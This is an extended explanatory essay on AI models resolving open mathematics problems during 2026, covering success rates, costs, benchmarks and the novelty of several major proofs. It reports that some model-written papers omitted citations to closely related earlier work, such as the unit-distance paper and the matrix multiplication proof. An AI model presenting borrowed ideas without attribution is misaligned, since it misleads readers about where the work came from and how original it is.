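According to Bloom, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős repeatedly said he believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know enough about towers of fields to finish. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who had thought about the problem a little, says it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample.

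Even someone who tried number fields would have met a discouraging result. Will Sawin points out that the natural generalization, which uses one fixed field and more primes, gives exactly Erdős's old bound, whichever field you choose. That calculation gives no reason to expect a sequence of ever larger fields to do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from varying fields of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" because so many choices interact and such attempts often fail.

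These obstacles matter less to a model that can try many approaches. Arul Shankar read the model's working and found that it spent most of its effort on counterexamples and moved quickly through ideas from many fields until it reached the crucial one, which it then pursued methodically.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the experts who commented on the proof could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying it. But without the model's proof, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. Her estimate can't be tested, and people who have just read a solution tend to underestimate how hard it was to find, as Tsimerman also warns. Still, if Wood is even partly right, the problem stayed open for lack of attention and contact between fields.

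Daniel Litt has a similar view. He compares the result with two other well-known problems that had short, clever solutions, the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture. Such problems may stay open because everyone working on them shares a wrong belief or doesn't know the right field. If so, Litt thinks, mathematicians have missed some good work because of specialization. He also calls this the first result AI produced autonomously that he finds exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of what is coming.

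### Recombination

A sceptic can object that the models only recombined known results, and the ingredients were largely known. Coding theorists had used the same towers of fields for decades, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had published an argument much like the one that produces the neighbours. Bloom notes that the result introduces no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

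But much good human mathematics would fail the same test. In the 1990s Gian-Carlo Rota recalled a number theorist who dismissed all of Erdős's own work as a few tricks used over and over. Rota answered that even the best mathematicians rely on a few tricks. Neither of the two proofs Litt used for comparison needed a new theory, and mathematicians admire both. Almost any proof uses known parts, so a proof should be judged by how hard it was to see that those parts could be combined.

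Gowers suggests measuring this by how much information an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. For the unit-distance result, he proposes three hints: look for a counterexample, generalize the best known construction, and try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. An expert might need a little more, but he guesses that the list would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of *different* distances among n points would need a much longer list, because it involved several surprising ideas. Gowers calls this wild speculation, and nobody has turned it into a working measure. But the idea explains how he could be relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, and still say that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

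By September, GPT-6 Astra had also proved a major conjecture of this kind, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, using a counting argument. The conjecture states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 1)n/2 connections contains every tree with k connections. *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026) then extended the argument to a more general conjecture. Models' successes were therefore no longer limited to counterexamples, although the proof relied on counting, one of the oldest techniques in combinatorics.

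A new combination of known results can also help mathematicians solve other problems. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom and three other mathematicians used techniques related to the unit-distance proof to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The conjecture for whole numbers is still open.

A model's work is hardest to compare with a person's when it comes to credit. Wood notes that the model's paper did not properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas. If a person had written the paper, she says, readers would assume that person didn't know the earlier work and had found the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model that may have been trained on that work, so it is hard to tell how much of a proof the model adapted and how much it came up with itself.

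## How often models solve open problems

The proofs about primitive sets and unit distances show that models can solve hard open problems, but not how often they succeed. Calculating a success rate requires the number of problems attempted as well as the number solved, and people tend to announce only the number solved. Google's teams reported both for the Erdős problems, while OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of ten results gave only the successes.

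### Ten results in August 2026

The ten results came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI announced the following month as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each one resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on it. The fields include sphere packing, error-correcting codes, group theory, quantum games and the theory behind lattice cryptography. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* reports that every problem had been open for at least ten years, and most for far longer. For example, the general upper bound on the density of high-dimensional sphere packings had stood since 1978.

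Ehrhart's volume conjecture concerns how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is a grid point and its interior contains no other grid point. In the plane, the maximum area is 4.5, reached by the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). OpenAI's model determined the maximum in every dimension.

The cost of the results is unclear. OpenAI said the "total number of tokens" behind the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which taken literally means about $200 per problem. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports a cost of less than $2,000 for *each* problem. He also quotes a description of the problems that isn't in the announcement, so his figure may come from the longer paper released with it. Neither figure includes the later work of writing the manuscripts and formalizing the proofs.

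Willison complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The only information available is hearsay. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour from a mathematics blog that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the rate was at most 1% to 5%. The commenter also said that Noam Brown of OpenAI had mentioned failed attempts at other problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

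If the rumour is right and failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI spent between $10,000 and $100,000 per published result, depending on how you interpret the $2,000. OpenAI called the ten results "a selection", so the model may have solved more problems than the company published.

### The release of October 6

In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had tried the model on about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), but OpenAI says a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure.

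The overall rate is 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%. Published counts differ slightly. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives 719 papers, because OpenAI removed three of the 722. Some accounts give 377 groups instead of 372, which would still make the rate about 9%.

The 372 groups include partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and says the model solved special cases of another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted.

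A partial result can still be a major one. One paper in the release proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough, so the minimum is either six or seven.

The results also depend on one another. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The same has been known for whole-number solutions since 1970. The proof relies on two other papers from the same release, so an error in either would also affect this result.

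The problems came from many fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, together about a fifth of the release. The early successes on Erdős problems were much more concentrated in combinatorics and number theory.

OpenAI withheld the model and most of the record of its work. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs come with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. This makes it difficult to check how much help the prompts contained.

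### The cost of a result, including failures

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

To include the failures, let p be the success rate, c the average cost of a successful attempt and f the average cost of a failed one. There are (1 − p)/p failures for every success, so:

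Average cost per result = c + f × (1 − p)/p

At a success rate of 9.3%, there are about 9.75 failed attempts for each result. If a failed attempt takes three hours, as a successful one does, a result takes an average of about 32 hours of computing and costs roughly $1,100 to $11,000. The success rate for full solutions is only about 5.9%, so each one takes about 51 hours and costs roughly $1,700 to $17,000.

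The three-hour figure covers successful attempts, and failed ones could take more or less time. Failures are short when a model soon gives up on hard problems, as several did in *OpenFrontiers*. If each failure takes one hour, a result takes about 13 hours, including the failed attempts. But failures could easily take longer than successes if the model works until it exhausts a large budget. At nine hours per failure, the total rises to about 91 hours per result.

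These are average prices for *some* result from a long list of problems. Someone who wants a particular problem solved can't expect that spending $11,000 will be enough, because the model may have almost no chance of solving it however often it tries. The estimates also leave out the cost of training the model, choosing the problems and checking the papers.

Even so, at these prices it can make sense to try a whole list of problems, as Tao suggested for the neglected Erdős problems, and accept a failure rate above 90%.

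### How the choice of problems affects the rate

Suppose a model solves 20% of neglected questions and 1% of famous conjectures. On a list with four neglected questions for every famous conjecture, it solves about 16%. If you reverse the proportions, it solves about 5%. A company can therefore raise or lower the same model's success rate a good deal by changing the list.

In an extreme case, the rate is meaningless. Tao (2026) notes that anyone can produce any number of open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi. Most such questions are either so easy or so far beyond known techniques that trying them teaches little. Adding them to a list would push the rate towards 100% if they were easy and towards zero if they were impossible.

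Less extreme choices of problems also affect the solve rate. The rate is higher if the people choosing the problems know the model's strengths or leave out problems it has already failed to solve. A list of old problems lowers the rate, because people or earlier models have usually solved the easier ones. Vague statements and missing conditions can raise or lower it, since they make some problems trivial and others impossible.

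The table compares the October rate with others for open problems.

| System | Problems attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős problems stated in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 problems in geometric analysis | 9 | 10% |
| Internal version of Astra, August | About 500, according to a rumour | 10 published | 2% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, October | About 4,000 | 372, including about 234 in full | 9%, or 6% in full |

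The last column is not a reliable ranking of the systems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra has the highest rate, but it isn't necessarily stronger than the unreleased model, which solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. AlphaProof Nexus's rate is also hard to compare with the others because it had to write every proof in Lean. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but we can't conclude that the later model was worse without knowing how hard the problems in each set were.

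*How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note from the AI evaluation organization METR, points out that a prompt with no expert advice in it can still depend on experts, because they may have chosen the problem, helped to train the model or checked the answer. The October results may therefore have relied on expert judgment even though they came from a single prompt to a single agent.

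OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempts partly addresses Willison's complaint about undisclosed failures. But mathematicians would need a list of the other 3,600 or so problems to tell whether the model failed mainly on famous problems, in certain fields or on questions that nobody had stated properly.

### The most-discussed problems

The pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which avoids relying on a company's choice of problems. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before the count, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

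An older estimate gives a similar picture of the human rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them are still open a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, the number solved out of 100 in t years would be

100 × (1 − 2^(−t/100))

This gives about 21 problems in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, consistent with djbinder's total of fewer than 32. It gives about 0.35 problems for six months, so the recent rate was roughly 90 times higher. AI Impacts warns of biases in its data, for example because people may remember a conjecture partly for how long it stayed open. But such biases would have to be enormous to explain a 90-fold difference.

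Djbinder's 32% is the share of listed problems that were solved, regardless of who tried them or how many times, so it is not any model's success rate. Djbinder describes the recent solutions as coming from AI systems or from people with heavy AI assistance, so models did not necessarily work alone.

Two counts suggest that models are at least as likely as people to prove a general statement rather than refute one, although the Jacobian and unit-distance results had made it plausible that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples. In djbinder's analysis, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues find almost the same share in the October release, 78 of 372, or 21%. The two counts may overlap, since the October papers probably account for many of djbinder's AI results.

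Counting mentions measures how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which is only loosely related to how much they would learn from a solution. The Riemann hypothesis comes up often partly because so many papers assume it. Deep questions in small fields get few mentions, questions without a standard name can't easily be found by a search, and questions that nobody has thought of yet aren't counted at all.

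ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare two problems at a time and judge which is more important, considering both the effect a solution would have and the problem's fame. A statistical model turns these judgments into a ranking. The ranking doesn't depend on counting mentions, but the language models may have learned what is important from the same papers. By Leech and colleagues' count, the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems.

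### Lists fixed in advance

A stricter test is to choose the problems and rate their importance before anyone solves them. Epoch AI did this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began as a pilot with 14 problems. Unlike the original FrontierMath, it has no answer key, but a program can check any proposed solution. Epoch AI asked the contributing mathematicians to rate how significant a solution to each problem would be. The table gives an example from each level of significance.

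| Significance | Example |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Construct graphs that raise a lower bound for certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | Construct surfaces of a certain kind, in characteristic 3, with as many singular points as you like |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a group called M23 |
| Breakthrough | Find an algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing would untie a given knot |

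The contributors also guessed how long the best-qualified mathematician would need for a 50% chance of success. Their answers ranged from "one to four weeks" to "three to ten years", although many said these guesses might be no better than noise. Epoch AI wanted each problem to be at least 80% likely to have a solution that the program could recognize, so even a perfect solver might not score 100%.

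In the pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve "warm-up" versions with known answers but showed little promise on the open problems. They sometimes kept trying to optimize when a problem probably needed a new concept, or stopped after identifying a problem as open.

By early August 2026, AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems then on the list, mostly less interesting ones, according to the comment on Understanding AI. This 6% solve rate predates GPT-6 and the October release. Epoch AI's own tests also allow less computing than some of OpenAI's results may have used. Each model gets four runs per problem, with up to one million output tokens per run, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate up to 20 million tokens for an average October result.

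METR's note used older lists of open problems. Three problems on them had been fully or partly solved with AI in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list, one of Ben Green's 100 open problems, and one part of a two-part problem on Green's list. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

Green's list was too short to reveal a moderate increase in the rate of solutions so soon. Mathematicians resolved 13 of its problems from 2019 to 2025, or nearly two a year, which is about 1.2 every eight months. In the eight months after Green last revised the list, in December 2025, people and models resolved two problems and half of another. If solutions arrive at random, a rough calculation gives a 13% chance of three or more in that time even at the old rate.

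Other measures produced larger numbers but were harder to interpret. METR found that monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but the count includes papers regardless of their value.

OpenFrontiers-Bench, from October 2026, contains 200 problems, of which 110 were open at the start of the year and have since been solved. Published accounts credit an AI system with the key mathematics in 55 of the 110. The AI share rose from 14 of the 34 problems solved in the first half of the year to 41 of the 76 solved between July and September. *OpenFrontiers* tests seven agents on a selection of 40 solved and ten open problems, and accepts only proofs in Lean.

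Without access to outside sources, no agent solved more than seven of the 40 problems, and some solved none. Most successes were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. With access to the live web, the best agent solved 27, but nearly always after finding the published solution. No agent solved an open problem without finding a published solution.

AI systems solved half of the 110 problems, but the agents tested on a sample of them did badly. The first group of results includes only successes, often from stronger unreleased models and after an unknown number of attempts. The agents had to attempt every problem they were given, with a three-hour limit, and all their results counted. The benchmark also doesn't test a model on problems that its predecessors or relatives helped solve. A published AI solution is therefore weak evidence that another model,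 or even the same one, will solve a similar problem when asked.

### Problems that still resist

A problem that models failed to solve in August may have been solved by December. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems that Brown mentioned.

Matrix multiplication is another example. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, and mathematicians have been lowering the exponent since 1969. METR noted in August that six improvements since 2010, all made by people, had lowered it by only 0.0024, to 2.371339. Fortnow's list of the October papers includes a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, which is an improvement about 50 times as large as those six combined.

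Some problems have remained difficult even though a proposed solution is easy to check. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) described the race to find elliptic curves of high rank as showing AI's current limits. The equation y² = x³ − 2, for instance, defines an elliptic curve with the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, another solution in fractions. Repeating this and similar steps produces every solution in fractions from the first one, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 20 needs 20 independent starting points. Checking that given points are independent is routine, but no known method produces curves of ever higher rank.

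Finding a polynomial for M23 is difficult in a similar way. A polynomial of degree 23 has 23 roots, and for a typical one, all 23! (about 2.6 × 10²²) permutations of the roots count as symmetries. The problem is to find a polynomial with exactly the 10,200,960 symmetries in M23. Nearly every polynomial fails, and a failure gives little indication of what to change. Epoch AI thinks a solution will probably require a new concept rather than a larger search.

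A problem can be hard to solve even when a solution would be easy to check. For 38 of the 90 unsolved problems in OpenFrontiers-Bench, a single finite object would settle the question in one direction. In each case, nobody has found the object, and no agent has proved that it doesn't exist.

For many famous problems, mathematicians and models have settled special cases but not the full question. ProofAtlas puts 243 of its 500 problems in this category, and about 100 of the 372 results in the October release are of this kind. An existing method may be enough for a special case, while the general case may require a way to treat many different situations at once.

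Problems that require a new theory may be the hardest for models, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance. In July, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. It doesn't expect to know which of its open problems need more than known techniques until someone solves them.

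## Whether the machine's proofs contain new ideas

In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that AI results had only applied known techniques. Several of the most famous AI proofs appeared later, and specialists have examined three of them. These three settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and an old question about minimum spanning trees.

### Ways a proof can be new

The first proof of any open problem gives a new result, but its method may be old. A proof can combine methods for the first time, as in the unit-distance proof, which applies towers of number fields to points in the plane. It can contain a new technique, such as a lemma or construction that does what no earlier tool could. Most rarely, it introduces a concept that other mathematicians then use in their own questions and theorems. For instance, Évariste Galois used groups of symmetries of a polynomial's roots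 to find out which equations have a solution formula, and groups became a basic concept throughout mathematics.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new techniques in 38 of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released in October. For each group, an AI system read the paper, picked out up to three techniques and looked for precedents. The possible verdicts were "new", "new combination", "incremental" and "unclear". Several techniques were judged new, but often the new part was the use of an established method in a new setting. Xie found no new foundational theory.

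"New" here means only that a search found no precedent, and some of the searches were not thorough. Precedents are also easy to miss because the papers don't always cite them. For example, the proof that lowered the matrix multiplication exponent follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li without mentioning it.

A combination of ideas can surprise even the person who invented one of them. The mathematician Roman Sauer likes to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in moving systems. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

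### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function starts out as a sum over the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For example, ζ(2) is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that ζ(s) also equals the product of 1/(1 − 1/p^s) over all primes p, which is why it contains information about the primes.

Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number a + bi, whose real part is a. The sum has a finite value only if the real part is above 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other s except 1. A zero is a value of s for which ζ(s) = 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. All the others have real parts between 0 and 1, a region that mathematicians call the critical strip. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that their real parts all equal 1/2.

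A zero with real part β makes the number of primes up to x swing above and below the standard estimate by roughly x^β. The further to the right a zero lies, the less regular the primes are. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the estimate is off by at most about 10⁴⁰ if every zero in the strip has real part 1/2, but it could be off by about 10⁷⁰ if real parts can be as large as 7/8.

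Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along the right-hand edge of the critical strip, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. Nobody could exclude them from a strip of any fixed width. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that the real parts of all the zeros are below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Zeros in the critical strip come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so this also excludes real parts below 1/8, and the two excluded regions together make up a quarter of the strip.

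The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe patterns such as how many primes end in a given digit. It implies a conjecture by Ivan Vinogradov about the remainders of square numbers. Squares that aren't multiples of 7 leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so the smallest remainder that no square leaves is 3. Vinogradov conjectured that when 7 is replaced by a prime p, this smallest remainder grows more slowly than any fixed power of p.

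Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for the proof, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that, in a sense, most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis follow from the weaker version. The full proof came six weeks later.

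### How the proof reaches 7/8

The paper is 199 pages long. Xie summarizes its main devices, and Baiying Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, reconstructs the argument step by step. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Let μ(n) be 0 if the square of some prime divides n. Otherwise, let it be 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The series μ(1)/1^s + μ(2)/2^s + … equals 1/ζ(s), which becomes infinite at a zero. If there is a zero with real part β, the sum of μ(n) for n up to D must therefore sometimes be about as large as D^β. To rule out the zero, it is enough to show that the 1s and −1s cancel better than that.
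2. The proof moves to the numbers a + bω, where ω is a complex cube root of 1. In this system, a "sixth-power symbol" assigns to each pair of numbers u and n one of the six sixth roots of 1, or 0 if u and n share a factor. Multiplying each μ(n) by this symbol gives a different sum for every u. If u is itself a sixth power, the symbol is always 1 or 0, so the sum is almost the same as the original one.
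3. Adding up these sums over many values of u, with a standard method called Poisson summation, connects them with cubic Gauss sums. These are complex numbers whose sizes are easy to calculate but whose directions vary irregularly.
4. Cubic Gauss sums are also the coefficients of the cubic theta function, which Kubota and Patterson studied in the 1970s. A symmetry of this function makes it possible to replace the sixth-power symbols with quadratic symbols, which are always 1, −1 or 0. For quadratic symbols, a known inequality called a large sieve guarantees very good cancellation on average.
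5. The proof now has two descriptions of the same average, whose length depends on a large number Z. The symmetry and the large sieve show that the average is at most about Z^(3/16). But a zero with real part β would contribute about Z^(β − 11/16). The two descriptions agree only if β − 11/16 is at most 3/16, so β is at most 7/8.

The last step requires the contributions from the other values of u to be small. The proof shows that a large contribution would force two further sums to be large at the same time, which can happen for only a limited number of values of u.

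The argument has two stages. A simpler version of the average gives a limit of 11/12. The second stage builds selected primes into the average. If their combined size is Z^ℓ, the limit becomes

11/12 − ℓ/4

which equals 7/8 for ℓ = 1/6. The first stage is still necessary, because a counting step in the second relies on there being no zeros beyond 11/12.

### A synthesis of well-known ideas

Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine. Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

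Dunn is well placed to judge because the proof uses techniques that he and Radziwiłł developed. The outline also supports his view. The theta function dates from the 1970s, the quadratic large sieve is older work too, and the connection between sums of μ(n) and zeros of the zeta function is older still.

Xie found no earlier use of the theta function's symmetry to bound sums of μ(n). Xie rated the overall design as a combination that leans towards new, and the other main devices as incremental. Leech and colleagues report that the paper also proves a new sieve, although the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Xie lists no sieve among the new devices and puts two large sieves among the borrowed tools, so it's unclear how much of the paper's sieve is new.

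The switch to quadratic symbols may look more obvious in hindsight than it was. A number theorist might first have tried the general large sieve for sixth-power symbols, but its bound is too weak for this argument. *A matching lower bound for the sextic large sieve* (2026) indicates that the general inequality can't be improved enough to help. As with the unit-distance problem, the obvious generalization was not enough, and the proof needed an unexpected route through known mathematics.

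### The Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, you give each variable one of k labels. Each constraint links two variables, and the label of either one determines the label of the other. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and you count in a circle, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints

y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 2

cannot all hold, because together they would make x equal to x + 4, which is x + 1 on this circle. Any two of them can hold.

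You can easily check whether all the constraints in a game can hold at once by trying each label for one variable and following the constraints to the others. This method doesn't work when even a few constraints have to fail, because you don't know which ones to ignore.

In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem is then extremely hard. His conjecture implies that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the constraints can hold from games in which at most 1% can. This means that a fast method for telling them apart would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The full conjecture covers percentages as close to 100 and 0 as you like.

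The conjecture matters because it implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible. One such method is a fast algorithm from the 1990s for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The algorithm always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

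### A code with a noise test

To prove a statement like this, complexity theorists turn a known NP-hard problem into a unique game. They usually encode each possible answer as a long table and design a test that a table passes only if it comes close to encoding a single answer.

The best-known encoding is the long code, which represents each label as a table. If there are k labels, each table has an entry for every string of k bits, and the table for label 3 lists the third bit of each string. To test a table, you pick a random string, flip each bit with a probability of 1% and check whether the table has the same entry for the old and new strings. The table for label 3 fails only when the third bit flips, which happens 1% of the time. A table that lists whichever bit is more common in each string doesn't favour any label, and for large k it fails about 6% of the time. Flipping bits therefore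 helps detect tables that depend a little on many bits instead of entirely on one.

OpenAI's proof uses a different code, which Xie describes as a "latent alphabet gadget". A nonlinear rule assigns a label to every point in a hidden space of bit strings, which is much larger than the set of labels. Shifting a point by a given label shifts the rule's output by the same label. The noise moves points but rarely changes the output, while any sufficiently varied family of linear functions on the space detects the noise at least one time in eight. A dishonest table can therefore do well only if most of it has a simple structure, and a theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra already dealt with such tables.

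The construction starts with a small block of three quadratic formulas, x₂x₃, x₁x₃ and x₁x₂, and combines such blocks recursively. In 2018 Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose, but could not fit them together with the rest of a proof. The new proof keeps the simpler test and changes the noise. Xie found no precedent for this and judged it new, although the rest of the argument consists largely of existing theorems.

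Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, had a similar impression when the proof came out. Her husband published her text messages from that night in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She described a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which was neither the long code nor a more compact version called the short code. She still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code based on half-spaces. Her first evening's reading and an AI-assisted literature search are both provisional evidence, but both suggest that the same part of the proof is new.

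Moshkovitz also called the paper "horribly written" and said that nobody could read it without help from AI. It relies on earlier work without explaining how this gets around known impossibility results, and many of its citations are irrelevant or confusing. When she wanted to know how reliably the noise test accepts honest tables and rejects dishonest ones, Astra had to piece the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. Bad writing makes originality harder to judge because readers have to work out for themselves which step overcame the old obstacles.

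The model was prompted with a different question from the conjecture. Xie reports that, according to the released summary of the model's working, the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on the limits of a standard approximation method.

People were making progress as well. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of an AI proof spread in September.

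### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose it would cost 1 to build a road between towns A and B, 2 between B and C, 3 between A and C, and 4 between C and D. The cheapest way to connect all four towns is to build every road except A–C, at a total cost of 7. Computer scientists call such a network a minimum spanning tree. They had long wanted a deterministic algorithm, meaning one that makes no random choices, that finds one in linear time, which is at most a constant times m steps for m possible links. Randomized algorithms had reached linear time in the 1990s, and the best deterministic ones came so close to it that the remaining gap mattered for theory rather than practice.

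In November, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) closed the gap. A theorem by Pettie and Ramachandran already guaranteed a linear-time algorithm if a linear number of comparisons between costs is enough to find the tree. Khanna, Putterman and Song therefore had to show that a linear number is enough.

One of the paper's devices is a certificate called "Find and Project". Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapts it so that the problems left over for the algorithm to solve recursively contain less than 0.28% of the links it started from. If processing m links takes at most Cm comparisons and leaves at most 0.28% of them for the next round, the total is at most

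Cm × (1 + 0.0028 + 0.0028² + …)

or about 1.003Cm, which is still proportional to m.

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas in their paper were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Scott Aaronson quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). They say they verified, simplified and clarified the proof. We can't tell from this statement how far the ideas depart from earlier algorithms.

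### The three proofs compared

| | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Unique Games Conjecture | Minimum spanning trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main novelty | An unexpected combination of known methods | A new code and noise test | An algorithm whose main ideas the authors credit to AI |
| Important older parts | Cubic theta function, quadratic large sieve | Theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra, standard hard problems | Theorem by Pettie and Ramachandran |
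| Explanation by people | Number theorists have reconstructed the argument | Specialists had only begun to read it in October | The human authors simplified it before publication |
| Later use of the method | Several papers | None known | At least one paper within days |

The Unique Games proof has the strongest claim to a new technique, so it is no longer accurate to say that models only apply known ones. But a proof's importance doesn't depend only on its originality. Lichtman called the quasi-Riemann proof the most significant AI achievement in mathematics so far, by a wide margin, even though Dunn could recognize its ingredients.

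### What later papers have used

A practical test of a new idea is whether it helps with other problems. This test should separate the method from the result, because a paper can cite a theorem without using anything from its proof.

Several papers use the result on zeros in this way. Cureton and Thorner extended it to the zeta functions of all number fields, with a limit of 31/32 instead of 7/8. *Irreducibility Testing of Sparse Polynomials over Integers is NP-hard* (2026) uses their theorem to estimate how many primes a number field has up to a given size. *All totally real abelian number fields of class number one are Euclidean* (2026) shows that certain number systems with unique factorization into primes also allow a form of division with remainder. The paper describes the step it borrows, the existence of a zero-free strip, as "once worth a Fields Medal", and its proof needs a strip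 only one millionth wide.

*A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) also uses the 7/8 theorem, lowering the best upper bound on the constant Λ from 0.2 to 0.13963. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis the following month made this result obsolete, because the hypothesis implies that Λ is at most 0. The applications to number fields may last longer, since the Riemann hypothesis concerns only the ordinary zeta function.

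The Unique Games theorem is useful in the same way, because many theorems already depended on the conjecture. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), for example, starts from the hardness of Unique Games to prove one of its main results. Mathematicians can use the theorem like this without understanding the latent alphabet gadget.

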